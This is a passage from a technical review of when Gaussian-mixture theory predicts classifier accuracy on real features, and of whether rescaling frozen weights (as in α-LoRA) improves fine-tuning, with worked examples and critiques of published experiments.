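Seddik, Louart and colleagues (2020), in *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data Behave as...*, gave an early argument that network features might be universal. They studied images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator turns a vector of Gaussian noise into an image, and the features that a second network computes from those images. Each layer of both networks can stretch distances only by a limited factor. Gaussian vectors are concentrated, meaning that any quantity that changes no faster than the vector itself stays close to its average, however large the dimension. Maps with limited stretching preserve this property, so the features of generated images are concentrated too, as long as the total stretching does not grow with the dimension.

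For mixtures of concentrated vectors, Seddik and colleagues derived a deterministic equivalent for the resolvent of the Gram matrix, which holds the inner products between all pairs of examples. This equivalent depends only on the mean and second moments of each class.

To test this, they generated 1500 images of mushrooms, pizzas and hamburgers and computed features with three standard image networks. They compared the eigenvalues and two leading eigenvectors of the features' Gram matrix with those for data drawn from a Gaussian mixture with the same means and covariances. Both matched closely, and the match was also good for real photographs of the same classes.

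This is evidence about the matrix that determines the trained weights, but the experiment did not measure test error. Concentration also does not make scores Gaussian. The coin-flip example satisfies the concentration condition, but its test error at p = n is less than a third of the surrogate's.

Dandi, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models*, made the missing condition explicit. Let x be a real example and g an example from the surrogate. For every class and every function φ with bounded slope, they require that

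E[φ(w·x) | class] − E[φ(w·g) | class] → 0

uniformly over all weight vectors w in the set where training takes place. In other words, the score must be Gaussian within each class for every classifier that training might choose. The other assumptions are more technical: the loss has bounded slope, the class means are bounded, and scores have tails no heavier than Gaussian ones. Dandi and colleagues suspect that universality may hold without these.

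Under these conditions, the minimum training loss has the same limit on the real data and on the surrogate, and the paper extends this result to test error. In its experiment, a GAN trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing photographs, generated the images, and a layer with random weights turned each image's 784 pixels into 1176 features. The task was to separate odd-numbered classes from even-numbered ones. The training and test errors of ridge and logistic classifiers agreed with those on a mixture of ten Gaussian clouds, one per class.

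Training favors directions that separate the classes, and the condition is most likely to fail in these directions because a few large terms can dominate the score.

### One non-Gaussian direction is enough

Mai and Liao (2025), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, found a model in which one can state exactly when universality fails. A linear factor mixture generates each example from p independent factors:

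x = Σₖ (y sₖ + eₖ) vₖ

The vₖ are fixed vectors, and each eₖ is noise with mean 0, variance 1 and a symmetric distribution. A small fixed number of factors have sₖ > 0, so their average depends on the class. These are the informative factors, and the rest are pure noise. Mai and Liao assume that the vₖ of the informative factors are perpendicular to the others and that every factor has a bounded fourth moment. If all the eₖ are Gaussian, the model is a Gaussian mixture.

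Their leave-one-out analysis gives the distribution of a new example's score. The noise factors and the errors in the weights add up to one Gaussian term, but the informative factors stay separate because there are only a few and each has a large weight. Training and test errors therefore match the surrogate's if and only if the noise in every informative factor is Gaussian, whatever the distribution of the noise factors. In a simulation with 600 examples and 200 features, uniform noise in the 199 uninformative factors left the scores Gaussian, while uniform noise in the single informative factor visibly changed their distribution.

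With the squared loss, the example weights are linear in the score, so the equations for the classifier involve only means and variances. As a result, a least-squares classifier trained on the surrogate is as accurate on real test data as one trained on real data, though its error on real data can differ from its error on the surrogate. Other losses produce different classifiers from the two datasets because they also depend on the shape of the distribution.

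This breaks the optimality of squared loss that Mai and Liao had proved for Gaussian mixtures in 2019. In one of their examples, two factors are informative, with strengths 1.5 and 0.5, and the stronger one has coin-flip noise. Multiplied by the label, the stronger factor equals 0.5 or 2.5, so it separates the classes perfectly. We can work out what happens with unlimited data and no penalty:

- The formula for the surrogate gives an error of 5.7%.
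- Least squares weights the factors 3 to 1, as it would for Gaussian noise, and its actual error is 1.1%.
- Logistic regression learns to ignore the weaker factor and makes no errors.

In their simulation, with 800 examples and 200 features, logistic regression was more accurate than squared loss, even when the latter used its best ridge penalty. Logistic regression was not more accurate when both factors had Gaussian noise.

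The same pattern appeared on Fashion-MNIST photographs. Mai and Liao used principal component analysis to find the informative directions and plotted each class's distribution along them. For coats and sandals, the distributions were strongly skewed. Every loss had a different accuracy on the real data than on the surrogate, and logistic regression was more accurate than squared loss. For dresses and sneakers, the distributions were close to Gaussian, accuracy on the surrogate was much closer to accuracy on the real data, and the choice of loss hardly mattered.

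In their fine-tuning theory, El Firdoussi and colleagues replace the cross-entropy loss with the squared loss, citing "Mai & Liao (2024)" for the claim that this is possible on Gaussian mixtures and, more generally, on data with finite fourth moments. The date fits the linear factor paper, which appeared as a preprint in October 2024. If that is the paper they mean, it supports the claim only in part. With bounded fourth moments, the squared loss can still be analysed exactly, but the paper shows that it can perform worse than cross-entropy. The 2019 proof is the better citation, though it covers only Gaussian mixtures. The theorems of El Firdoussi and colleagues are unaffected because their data are Gaussian, but the citation does not extend them to real features.

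### A criterion for general data

The factor model assumes independent factors, which real features need not have. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, allow features to depend on one another in any way, as long as the examples are concentrated. They split the trained weight vector w into its average over training sets, w̄, and a random remainder. The score of a new example is then approximately

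w·x ≈ w̄·x + an independent Gaussian number

The remainder is spread over all p directions, so it contributes a Gaussian term to the score. The score is therefore Gaussian exactly when w̄·x is. If x is a signal plus Gaussian noise, any departure from the Gaussian formula must come from the signal's projection onto w̄.

This criterion is unproven because it relies on a conjectured extension of the Gaussian min-max theorem to non-Gaussian data and on the assumption that w is asymptotically Gaussian. Yaakoubi and colleagues know of no counterexample to that assumption. The equations reproduce those of Mai and Liao for linear factor mixtures, and they matched the measured performance in a test that used raw pixels to separate handwritten 3s and 6s from 4s and 7s. In that test, the scores were clearly not Gaussian, and performance on the surrogate differed substantially from real performance.

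The paper also explains why a universality result for regression cannot be carried over to classification accuracy. In linear regression with a ridge penalty, the prediction error depends only on the mean and covariance of the features, even when the scores are not Gaussian, because squared error depends only on means and variances. Classification error depends on how much of the score distribution falls on the wrong side of zero, so the same argument does not apply.

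For fine-tuning, the criterion implies that a good pre-trained classifier makes the Gaussian formula less reliable. In the illustration with 40 target examples and γ = 0.1, only about 2.5% of the score's variance comes from the direction of the target mean if we train on the target data alone. Fine-tuning from a source with β = 0.9 at the best α raises this share to almost 60%.

Suppose the noise along the target mean is a coin flip and all other noise is Gaussian. A classifier trained on the target data alone is still 55.0% accurate, as the formula predicts, but the fine-tuned classifier is 69.5% accurate instead of the predicted 73.0%. A classifier pointing exactly along the target mean would be right only half the time, instead of the predicted 78.8%, because the signed feature is equally likely to be 1.8 or −0.2. In this case, better alignment with the target mean does not always improve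 accuracy.

This is consistent with the simulations of Ghane and colleagues, in which the formulas for fine-tuned linear models matched the errors on Bernoulli and chi-squared features. When there are many independent features and the signal is spread over them, no single term dominates the score.

Universality can also fail when the inputs are Gaussian. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) studies networks with a fixed random first layer and a trained last layer, on Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction. Beyond the regime where sample size and number of features grow in proportion to the input dimension, the first layer's outputs contain nonlinear functions of the few input directions that determine the label, and a Gaussian surrogate does not reproduce them.

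### When features share a hidden cause

In the coin-flip example, one feature carried the whole signal, but universality can also fail when every feature carries only a little of it. Garnier-Brun, Kulka and Lucibello (2026) show this in *Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data*, using a model loosely inspired by the layered structure of language and images.

The label is a value of +1 or −1 at the root of a binary tree. Each node passes its value to its two children, and each child independently flips it with probability ε. The features are the values of the p = 2^ℓ leaves after ℓ generations. By symmetry, a linear classifier trained on unlimited data gives every leaf the same weight, so it predicts the root by majority vote.

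The vote is a sum of p equally small terms, which are not independent because leaves share ancestors. A flip just below the root reverses the signal in half of the leaves. If exactly one of the root's two children flips, which happens with probability 2ε(1 − ε), the two halves of the tree carry opposite signals and the vote is wrong half the time. If both flip, with probability ε², the vote is usually wrong. These two cases alone put the error at about ε, and Garnier-Brun and colleagues prove that it is never below ε.

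The Gaussian surrogate has no such events. In the limit of a deep tree its error is

Φ( −√((2t² − 1)/(1 − t²)) ), where t = 1 − 2ε

which for small ε is of order e^(−1/(8ε)). At ε = 0.01, the surrogate's error is about 7 in 10 million, while the true error is at least 1 in 100. At ε = 0.05, the two are 3.5% and at least 5%. The gap closes as ε approaches 0.146, the point beyond which the leaves of a very deep tree carry no information about the root.

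Garnier-Brun and colleagues correct the theory by keeping the exact distribution along one direction, the vote, and approximating everything perpendicular to it as Gaussian. They have not proved that this approximation is valid, and their calculation uses the non-rigorous replica method, but the predicted errors agreed very well with logistic regression on simulated trees with between 64 and 16,384 leaves. Mai and Liao's equations similarly keep the informative factors exact and treat the rest as Gaussian.

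The tree model also violates the assumption that ‖μ‖ stays bounded. The distance between the class means grows with the depth of the tree, and so does the noise along that direction. When ε is between 0.080 and 0.146, a classifier therefore starts to do clearly better than chance with far fewer examples than features. At ε = 0.12, the number of examples it needs grows roughly like p^0.58.

### Clouds with heavy tails

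In the failures so far, a few directions or shared causes made the score non-Gaussian. Random differences in scale between examples are a separate problem. Adomaityte and colleagues study a mixture in which each example has its own noise variance Δ. If Δ is occasionally very large, the clouds have heavy tails.

The scale multiplies every term of the score, so adding more features does not average it out. For the averaging classifier, with an average Δ of 1, the error is the average over Δ of

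Φ( −‖μ‖² / √(Δ(‖μ‖² + η)) )

Suppose that 90% of examples have Δ = 0.5 and the other 10% have Δ = 5.5. With ‖μ‖ = 3 and p = n, the actual error is 1.1%, compared with 0.2% for the surrogate. Most of the errors come from the noisy 10%. When the signal is weak, the actual error is lower than the surrogate's. In the illustration with 40 target examples, averaging is 56.6% accurate, compared with 55.0% on the surrogate. Unlike in the coin-flip example, the gap remains when there are 25 features per example.

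Random scales also affect training. The number qᵢ is proportional to the example's scale, so it no longer approaches the same δ for every example. As Mai and Liao recount, El Karoui showed that the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix then depend on the distribution of the scales. The Marchenko–Pastur law and the factor h both change. If we condition on each example's scale, the Gaussian theory applies again, which is how Adomaityte and colleagues obtain exact equations.

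### Checking a network's features

The evidence on real data is limited. The clear failures occurred on images of clothing and digits, with features that did not come from a pre-trained network. Seddik and colleagues used pre-trained networks and found a good match, but they compared eigenvalues and eigenvectors, not errors. None of these experiments used features from a language model. Anyone applying the formulas should therefore test their own features, and a few simple checks cover most of the failures above.

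The most direct check uses a trained classifier's scores on held-out labelled examples. We multiply each score by its label and compute the mean M and variance V of the results. If the scores are Gaussian, the error is Φ(−M/√V), which we can compare with the actual fraction of mistakes. A histogram of the scores for each class shows where any difference comes from. The fine-tuned classifier is the best one to check, since the target-only classifier may pass simply because its weights are mostly noise.

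This takes more data than a small target task provides. Accuracy measured on 40 examples has a standard deviation of 7 points, which would hide the 3.5-point gap in the coin-flip example. With a thousand examples, the standard deviation is about 1.5 points. If the source examples are still available, they can be used in place of the target data, though the shape of the noise may differ between the two tasks.

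With more examples than features, we can also build a Gaussian surrogate for the real data, as Mai and Liao did. We estimate each class's mean and covariance, draw a Gaussian dataset of the same size, and train the same classifier on it. We then test this classifier on both Gaussian and real data, and compare each accuracy with that of a classifier trained and tested on real data. If only the accuracy on real data matches, the theory gives the right weights but the wrong accuracy, so we have to measure accuracy on real data.

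Comparing losses is another test, since the squared loss is optimal on a balanced Gaussian mixture with a shared covariance. If a well-tuned logistic classifier is clearly more accurate than a squared-loss classifier on balanced data, either the informative directions are not Gaussian or the classes have different covariances.

The squared distance of each example from its class mean can reveal random scales. For 1000 independent Gaussian features with equal variance, the standard deviation of these distances is about 4.5% of their average. Correlated Gaussian features, or ones with unequal variances, give a larger ratio, √(2 tr Σ²)/tr Σ, where Σ is the covariance within a class. A ratio far above this formula's value suggests heavy tails.

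Features can pass all of these checks and still violate the equal-noise assumption in the fine-tuning formulas. One can test this assumption by subtracting the class means, scaling the features so that their average variance is 1, and computing the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix. With 1000 features and 5000 examples, nearly all the eigenvalues would fall between 0.31 and 2.09, the Marchenko–Pastur edges, if the noise were equal. If they spread much more widely, the noise is unequal, and the formulas apply only after a rescaling that makes it equal.

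## Does rescaling the frozen weights improve real fine-tuning?

According to the theory, the frozen weights should be multiplied by a number α that is generally not 1. El Firdoussi and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on product reviews. They then tested a language model, replacing the single number with thousands of trainable scales. Accuracy rose in every comparison, by about one point on average in each experiment. Neither experiment shows that the gain comes from the mechanism in the theory.

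### Product reviews

The Amazon review dataset contains positive and negative reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. El Firdoussi and colleagues used all 12 ordered pairs of categories as source and target. They standardised 400 features, trained a ridge classifier on 2000 source reviews and fine-tuned it on 40 target reviews, with both penalties set to 1. The table gives average accuracies over three random seeds.

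| Source → target | Target data only | α = 1 | Theoretical α* | Accuracy at α* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books → DVDs | 64.1% | 75.7% | 2.47 | 77.4% |
| Books → electronics | 68.6% | 76.7% | 1.68 | 77.1% |
| Books → kitchen | 69.2% | 78.2% | 1.90 | 79.0% |
| DVDs → books | 63.4% | 75.2% | 2.47 | 77.6% |
| DVDs → electronics | 68.6% | 76.7% | 1.69 | 76.9% |
| DVDs → kitchen | 69.2% | 78.1% | 1.88 | 78.7% |
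| Electronics → books | 63.4% | 72.2% | 1.67 | 73.3% |
| Electronics → DVDs | 64.1% | 72.4% | 1.69 | 73.5% |
| Electronics → kitchen | 69.2% | 81.6% | 2.29 | 83.0% |
| Kitchen → books | 63.4% | 72.9% | 1.84 | 74.3% |
| Kitchen → DVDs | 64.1% | 73.2% | 1.82 | 74.2% |
| Kitchen → electronics | 68.6% | 80.1% | 2.31 | 81.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning is 8.0 to 12.3 points more accurate than training on target data alone. Using α* adds a further 0.2 to 2.4 points, 1.2 on average. As in the theory, using the source at all matters much more than choosing α well.

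The formula for α* needs the lengths of the two class means and their alignment β. El Firdoussi and colleagues estimated these "with the normalized data" and did not give a sample size, but the alignments they report imply that they used far more than 40 target reviews. β is the inner product of the two means divided by the squared length of the source mean, so dividing β for one direction of transfer by β for the reverse direction gives the ratio of the two squared lengths. These ratios are consistent across categories. For example, the kitchen-to-electronics ratio is 1.08 and the electronics-to-books ratio is 1.39. Their product is 1.51, which nearly matches the kitchen-to-books ratio of 1.52. If each target mean came from its own sample of 40 reviews, two such values would typically differ by 20% or more. Each category therefore seems to have a single estimated mean, used as both source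 and target.

That mean cannot be estimated from 40 reviews either. Multiplying the two values of β for electronics and kitchen goods gives the squared cosine of the angle between their means, so the cosine is 0.86. With 400 standardised features, the average of 40 signed points contains noise of squared length 10, while the target-only accuracies suggest a squared signal strength of about 1.8. Two such averages would have a cosine of about 0.15 even if the true means were identical. Reaching 0.86 would take at least 1400 reviews per category. The last column of the table is therefore a best case, because this α* cannot be computed from 40 labelled reviews, and with 1400 it would be better to train on all of them.

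The experiment also leaves out an important baseline, the source classifier without fine-tuning. We can estimate its accuracy for electronics → kitchen from the formulas if we assume the noise is equal in every direction and infer the signal strengths from the target-only accuracies.

| Classifier for kitchen reviews | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, α = 1, γ = 1 | 85.1% | 81.6% |
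| Fine-tuned, best α, γ = 1 | 85.7% | 83.0% |
| Source classifier unchanged | 86.3% | – |
| Fine-tuned, α = 1, γ = 19 | 86.5% | – |

According to the formulas, the unchanged source classifier is more accurate than both fine-tuned classifiers that El Firdoussi and colleagues tested, and ordinary fine-tuning with a larger penalty is slightly more accurate still. The measured accuracies are about three points below the formulas' predictions, probably because the noise in real review features is unequal. The predictions are therefore only a reason to test the source classifier and the larger penalty on the real data. Until someone does, the gain from α* may only reflect a penalty that is too small.

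The spread across seeds is a poor measure of the uncertainty. The target-only classifier's accuracy on DVDs varies by 0.03 points, whereas drawing a new set of 40 reviews should change it by about two points. The three seeds probably reused the same target reviews.

### One scale per output

A layer of a neural network has a weight matrix W*, and each of its rows produces one output. El Firdoussi and colleagues treat each row as a frozen classifier with its own scale. Their method, α-LoRA, replaces W* with

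diag(α) W* + AB

where α is now a list with one number per row, and A and B are the small trainable matrices of ordinary LoRA. (LoRA has a setting that is also called alpha, but it multiplies the adapter AB instead of the frozen weights.)

There is no formula for the best scales in a deep network, so the algorithm learns them:

1. Set every scale to 1.
2. Train A and B as in ordinary LoRA.
3. After every T steps, draw a fresh batch of training examples and use it to take one gradient step on the scales.

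The fresh batch is meant to stop the scales from overfitting. It offers only partial protection, because the algorithm draws it from the same dataset that trains A and B.

Other methods had already put trainable scales on frozen weights. *Scaling & Shifting Your Features* (2022) tunes a frozen network by multiplying each feature by a trainable number and adding another. Scaling an output is the same as scaling the row of weights that produces it, so α-LoRA amounts to this scaling plus LoRA. DoRA, a LoRA variant from 2024, normalises each column of the adapted matrix and multiplies it by a trainable magnitude, and *BoRA* (2024) extends this to both rows and columns. Both methods apply the same scale to the frozen weights and the adapter. *MAP* (2025) is closer to the theory, since it learns one scale for each layer's normalised frozen weights and another for the normalised update.

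### Results on language tasks

El Firdoussi and colleagues compared α-LoRA with LoRA on six tasks from GLUE, a standard set of English language-understanding tests. They used roberta-base, a 2019 language model that is very small by current standards. Both methods trained the final classifier layer in full and added rank-8 adapters to the query and value matrices of the attention layers. The table gives means and spreads over three seeds, including the LoRA results from El Firdoussi's thesis.

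| Task | LoRA | α-LoRA | Gain | Adapter learning rate for α-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 74.01 ± 1.64 | 77.62 ± 0.59 | 3.61 | same |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 88.40 ± 0.31 | 89.46 ± 0.53 | 1.06 | doubled |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 94.00 ± 0.11 | 94.38 ± 0.01 | 0.38 | doubled |
| MNLI (does one text imply, contradict or leave open another?) | 85.77 ± 0.16 | 86.12 ± 0.06 | 0.35 | same |
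| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 91.95 ± 0.03 | 92.20 ± 0.13 | 0.25 | doubled |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 88.80 ± 0.02 | 88.86 ± 0.03 | 0.06 | same |

The pattern fits one prediction of the theory, that the source weight matters most when target data are scarce. RTE and MRPC have only a few thousand training examples each, while the other four tasks have between 67,000 and 393,000. But most changes to a training method make more difference on small datasets, so this is weak evidence for this theory.

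RTE provides the strongest evidence for the method, because its gain is the largest and both methods used the same learning rate there. The RTE accuracies are consistent with three runs on GLUE's public validation set of 277 examples. If so, the gain of 3.6 points is ten more correct answers per run, from 205 to 215. A single accuracy on 277 examples has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, so the result is promising but far from certain.

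On MRPC, SST-2 and QNLI, the doubled learning rate could explain part or all of the gain. Some of α-LoRA's other settings also differ between seeds of the same task. On QQP, for example, T is 1, 10 and 20 in the three runs. If the best setting was picked for each run, this would raise α-LoRA's average even if the method were no better than LoRA, which has no equivalent settings to pick.

A better baseline would be LoRA with a tuned learning rate. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), whose full title adds that "vanilla LoRA may suffice", compares several LoRA variants and cites theoretical work showing that tuning the learning rate is equivalent to tuning LoRA's own scaling factor. Similarly, in the linear model, multiplying the adapter by s has the same effect as dividing the penalty γ by s², and we saw that a better penalty can often replace a better α.

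*BiDoRA* gives some support for training scales separately. It splits DoRA's training into two nested optimisation problems and is significantly more accurate than DoRA on GLUE. But DoRA's magnitudes scale the frozen weights and the adapter together, so this result does not show that the frozen weights need their own scale.

### Do the learned scales match the theory?

On RTE, the learned scales lie between 0.85 and 1.14, whereas the theoretical values in the Amazon experiment lie between 1.7 and 2.5. Part of the reason is that the training schedule limited how far the scales could move. The RTE runs lasted about 1500 steps and updated the scales every 20 steps with a learning rate of 0.005. The Adam optimiser usually moves a parameter by at most about its learning rate per update, so 75 updates could change a scale by roughly 0.4, which is too little to reach 1.7.

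This limit did not apply on MNLI, where the algorithm updated the scales at each of about 60,000 steps with twice the learning rate. The scales' averages and quartiles still stayed between about 0.8 and 1.4.

In a real network, the best α is likely to be near 1. In the linear model, a best α above 1 largely undoes the shrinkage from the source's ridge penalty, but the weights of roberta-base have not been shrunk in a similar way. Pre-training also fitted the later layers to the current scale of the earlier layers' outputs, so a large change in scale would disrupt them.

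The scales may also help for a reason that has nothing to do with weighting the source. We can rewrite the α-LoRA matrix as

W* + (diag(α) − I)W* + AB

The middle term is an extra update whose rank can be as high as 768, the number of rows. The adapter AB has rank 8, so it cannot reproduce this update. In the linear model the adapter has no rank limit and could make any such change itself, so α matters only because the penalty discourages large adapters. The theorem covers one layer with one output, so it cannot be used to work out how much of the GLUE gain comes from the extra update. Using a single scale for each matrix could test this, and would be closer to the theory.

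The scales also increase the number of trainable parameters by more than the 0.02% that El Firdoussi and colleagues report. Each adapted matrix has 768 scales and 12,288 adapter weights, so the increase is 6% relative to the adapters and about 2% if we include the classifier layer. The published figure may be the fraction 0.02 with a percent sign added by mistake.

After training on RTE, El Firdoussi and colleagues also tested the learned scales by adding a constant to all of them or multiplying them all by a constant. Accuracy was highest with the scales unchanged and fell towards 50% for large changes. We would expect this whether or not the scales are useful, because A and B had adapted to these particular values. Testing whether the learned scales are better than 1 requires retraining the adapter with the scales fixed at 1, which is the LoRA baseline.

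El Firdoussi and colleagues posted the paper in October 2025, and nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the GLUE results.

### Rescaling other networks

Earlier experiments on image classifiers tested a simpler intervention, multiplying all the pre-trained weights by the same number before fine-tuning. In *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (2023), Lippl and Lindsey pre-trained a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on 98 of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 image dataset, then fine-tuned it to distinguish the other two. Shrinking the weights improved accuracy. In the same experiment with a vision transformer, whose architecture is closer to a language model's, both shrinking and enlarging the weights reduced accuracy.

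The ResNet result points in the opposite direction from the linear theory, where the best α is usually above 1 in the examples. The reason is that the scale does a different job. Lippl and Lindsey study a diagonal linear network, in which the coefficient of each feature is the product of two trained weights. Among the solutions that fit the target data, fine-tuning selects the one with the smallest total penalty. If w is the new coefficient of a feature and w̃ its pre-trained coefficient, the penalty is roughly

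- proportional to |w| if w̃ is very small, which favours using few features
- w²/|w̃| if w̃ is large, which favours reusing many pre-trained features

Shrinking the pre-trained weights puts the network between these two cases, so that it reuses only some of the pre-trained features. This helps if the new task depends on a small subset of the old features. In the linear mixture model, by contrast, α sets how much the old classifier counts relative to the target data.

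Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, extended this work by varying the scale of different parts of the network, again with a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100. Scaling down the final classification layer after pre-training improved fine-tuning at intermediate sample sizes. So did starting the earlier layers at a smaller scale before pre-training, although the ranking of the individual scales was not always consistent. In small transformers that learned modular addition, a smaller scale in the earlier layers also generally gave lower error. Most of these changes are made before pre-training, so they do not help someone who downloads a finished model.

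Part of the ResNet gain may have a simpler cause: shrinking the weights can act like raising the learning rate. ResNets use batch normalisation, which brings the outputs of each layer to a standard size. Shrinking the weights just before batch normalisation leaves the normalised outputs unchanged, but makes every gradient step larger relative to the weights. An experiment on rescaling should therefore tune the learning rate for each scale. Anguita and colleagues name batch normalisation as one way a ResNet differs from their theory.

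The effect of rescaling also depends on how fine-tuning starts. Lippl and Lindsey reset the network's predictions to zero before fine-tuning and kept only the features. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) studies fine-tuning that leaves the pre-trained coefficients in place. When the initial scale is small, the main part of the penalty depends only on which pre-trained coefficients are nonzero and on their signs. Multiplying all the coefficients by a positive number changes neither, so it should make little difference in that setting.

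Researchers still disagree about whether to scale frozen weights at all. *Bi-Phase Training* (2026) trains networks from scratch on top of a fixed random matrix, with trainable scales for its rows and columns and a low-rank update that it periodically merges into the matrix. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves the frozen weights unscaled. It requires every row of the adapted matrix to have length 1, and the usual method would rescale the frozen row along with the adapter. It rescales only the adapter, so the adapted matrix always differs from the frozen one by a low-rank update.

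## Do exact theories of richer models reach the same conclusions?

The Gaussian mixture theory describes a single weight vector and an adapter that can move it in any direction, whereas LoRA's low-rank updates can change only a small part of what pre-training learned. Several recent papers solve models that include low-rank updates, training dynamics or learned features. They mostly agree with the mixture theory about which sources are useful, but they give a different rule for rescaling the frozen weights and show that a good source can slow fine-tuning.

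### LoRA on an attention layer

Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model*, study a single attention layer, the part of a language model that decides how much each token (a word or piece of a word) should draw on the others. In their model, a sequence has a fixed number T of tokens, each a vector of p independent Gaussian numbers. The layer has a p × p matrix S and gives tokens a and b the score

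x_a·Sx_b / p

It centres the scores, passes them through an activation function such as the softmax, and uses the results to mix the tokens.

The pre-training labels come from a true matrix S*, with noise of strength Δ added to the scores. Pre-training estimates S* by penalised least squares, giving a matrix Ŝ. This takes a number of sequences N proportional to p², because S* has about p² unknown entries. The fine-tuning labels come from S* plus a rank-one matrix w*w*ᵀ. Fine-tuning freezes Ŝ, adds a rank-one matrix wwᵀ to it, and learns only the vector w, using a number of sequences n proportional to p. One of the paper's experiments uses N = 0.1p² and n = 3p, which for p = 1000 would mean 100,000 pre-training sequences and 3000 fine-tuning sequences.

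The errors depend on the trained weights only through a few averages, called order parameters. Three of them describe pre-training:

- Q₀ is the average squared entry of S*.
- Q is the average squared entry of Ŝ.
- M is the average product of matching entries of Ŝ and S*.

In this section, Q and M denote these numbers, not the resolvent and the mean score. Two similar averages, q and m, describe the length of w and its overlap with w*. Two more numbers, V and v, measure how strongly a training example affects its own scores, as δ does for ridge.

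On a new sequence, the frozen layer's score and the true score, including noise, are jointly Gaussian, because each is a sum over about p² terms. For two different tokens their variances are Q and Δ/2 + Q₀, and their covariance is M. The difference between them therefore has variance

Δ_eff = Δ/2 + Q₀ − 2M + Q

This is the paper's main result: to the adapter, the errors of pre-training look like extra label noise. With a linear activation, pre-training affects fine-tuning in no other way. The adapter cannot remove this noise, since a rank-one update cannot correct p² entries. If we scale w* so that its average squared entry is 1, the test error after fine-tuning is

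(1 + 1/T)(Δ_eff + 1 − 2m² + q²)

Without an adapter, the second bracket is Δ_eff + 1, and a perfect adapter reduces it to Δ_eff. The paper's formula for the case without an adapter has a smaller coefficient on Δ_eff, which contradicts the paper's definition of the noise. The adapter also adds (1 + 1/T)q² to the error on the original task, a simple form of forgetting.

With a softmax, the two scores no longer matter only through their difference, but Δ_eff still captures most of the effect of pre-training. The derivation combines two earlier results using statistical physics methods that mathematicians have proved correct for similar models but not for this one. Simulations with p between 150 and 10,000 agreed closely with the result.

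With a linear activation, the test error on the pre-training task is (1 + 1/T)Δ_eff. The pre-training penalty that minimizes this error is therefore also best for fine-tuning on new sequences, as in the mixture model.

### The best scale for the frozen matrix

Suppose we multiply Ŝ by a base scale α before fine-tuning. (Duranthon and colleagues call this factor β and use α for a ratio of sample sizes.) This multiplies M by α and Q by α², so

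Δ_eff(α) = Δ/2 + Q₀ − 2αM + α²Q

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best scale, α = M/Q, which reduces the noise to Δ/2 + Q₀ − M²/Q.

For example, if Q₀ = 2, Δ = 0.5, M = 1.2 and Q = 1.6, the effective noise is 1.45. Multiplying Ŝ by the best scale, 0.75, lowers the noise to 1.35. If a stronger penalty had halved every entry of Ŝ, M would be 0.6 and Q would be 0.4. The noise would again be 1.45, and rescaling by the new best scale, 1.5, would again lower it to 1.35. After rescaling, the noise depends on Ŝ only through its alignment with S*, just as the best accuracy in the mixture model depends on the frozen vector only through ρ.

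The ratio M/Q is the least-squares coefficient for predicting the true scores from the frozen layer's scores. The rescaling rule of Ghane and colleagues is the same coefficient with class labels in place of the true scores. The α* of El Firdoussi and colleagues differs because it also depends on the number of target examples, the fine-tuning penalty and the target signal strength.

The two theories disagree because the mixture model's adapter can relearn the whole weight vector, while a rank-one adapter cannot relearn Ŝ. In the mixture model, α therefore has to balance the old classifier against the estimate from the target data. In the rank-one case, the best α is the one that makes the frozen layer most accurate by itself. LoRA on a language model is closer to the rank-one case. An ideal Bayesian estimate of S* has M = Q, so its best scale is exactly 1. This is consistent with the learned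 scales near 1 in the GLUE experiments, although those networks are much more complicated.

By the same formula, an unscaled frozen matrix (α = 1) gives more noise than no frozen matrix (α = 0) if M/Q is below one half. This could happen if pre-training had badly overfitted, and rescaling would fix it. In a simulation with p = 800, rescaling lowered the fine-tuning error, and the best factor was about 0.8 times M/Q.

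### Reusing and choosing fine-tuning data

So far the fine-tuning sequences were new. Duranthon and colleagues also consider fine-tuning on sequences from the pre-training set, with labels for the new task. With a linear activation, the effective noise becomes

Δ_eff / (1 + 4V/T²)²

This is the leave-one-out relation from ridge classification, with 4V/T² in place of δ. As the pre-training penalty goes to zero, V goes to infinity and Ŝ reproduces the old labels exactly. Subtracting the old labels from the new ones then leaves only the contribution of w*, so the adapter recovers w* well.

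However, a matrix that has memorised its training set is less accurate on new sequences. In an experiment with p = 1000, almost no pre-training penalty gave the best recovery of w*, but a penalty of about 0.3 gave the lowest test error on both tasks. The best penalty therefore depends on whether the goal is to predict well or to learn w* itself. This conflict cannot arise in the mixture model with equal noise, because accuracy there depends only on how close the classifier is to the target direction.

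The benefit of memorising depends on the old and new labels of a sequence containing the same noise, which may not be true in practice. If the new labels had fresh noise, a matrix that had memorised the old labels would leave an effective noise of Δ, twice as much as the true matrix S* would.

The theory also suggests which sequences to label when labels are expensive. The rule is to compute the frozen layer's scores for a large pool of unlabelled sequences and label those whose scores are closest to zero. Among these sequences the frozen layer's scores barely vary, and the effective noise falls to

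Δ/2 + Q₀ − M²/Q

The best rescaling gives the same value. With a linear activation and Ŝ at its best scale, the remaining error is independent of the frozen score, so selecting sequences by that score cannot reduce it further. In simulations with a softmax, selection improved both the test error and the recovery of w* at every noise level, but the baseline used randomly chosen sequences and an unscaled matrix. Duranthon and colleagues add that the rule would need extending for data with several distinct groups, because it samples only a narrow range of scores.

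### Why strong pre-training can slow LoRA down

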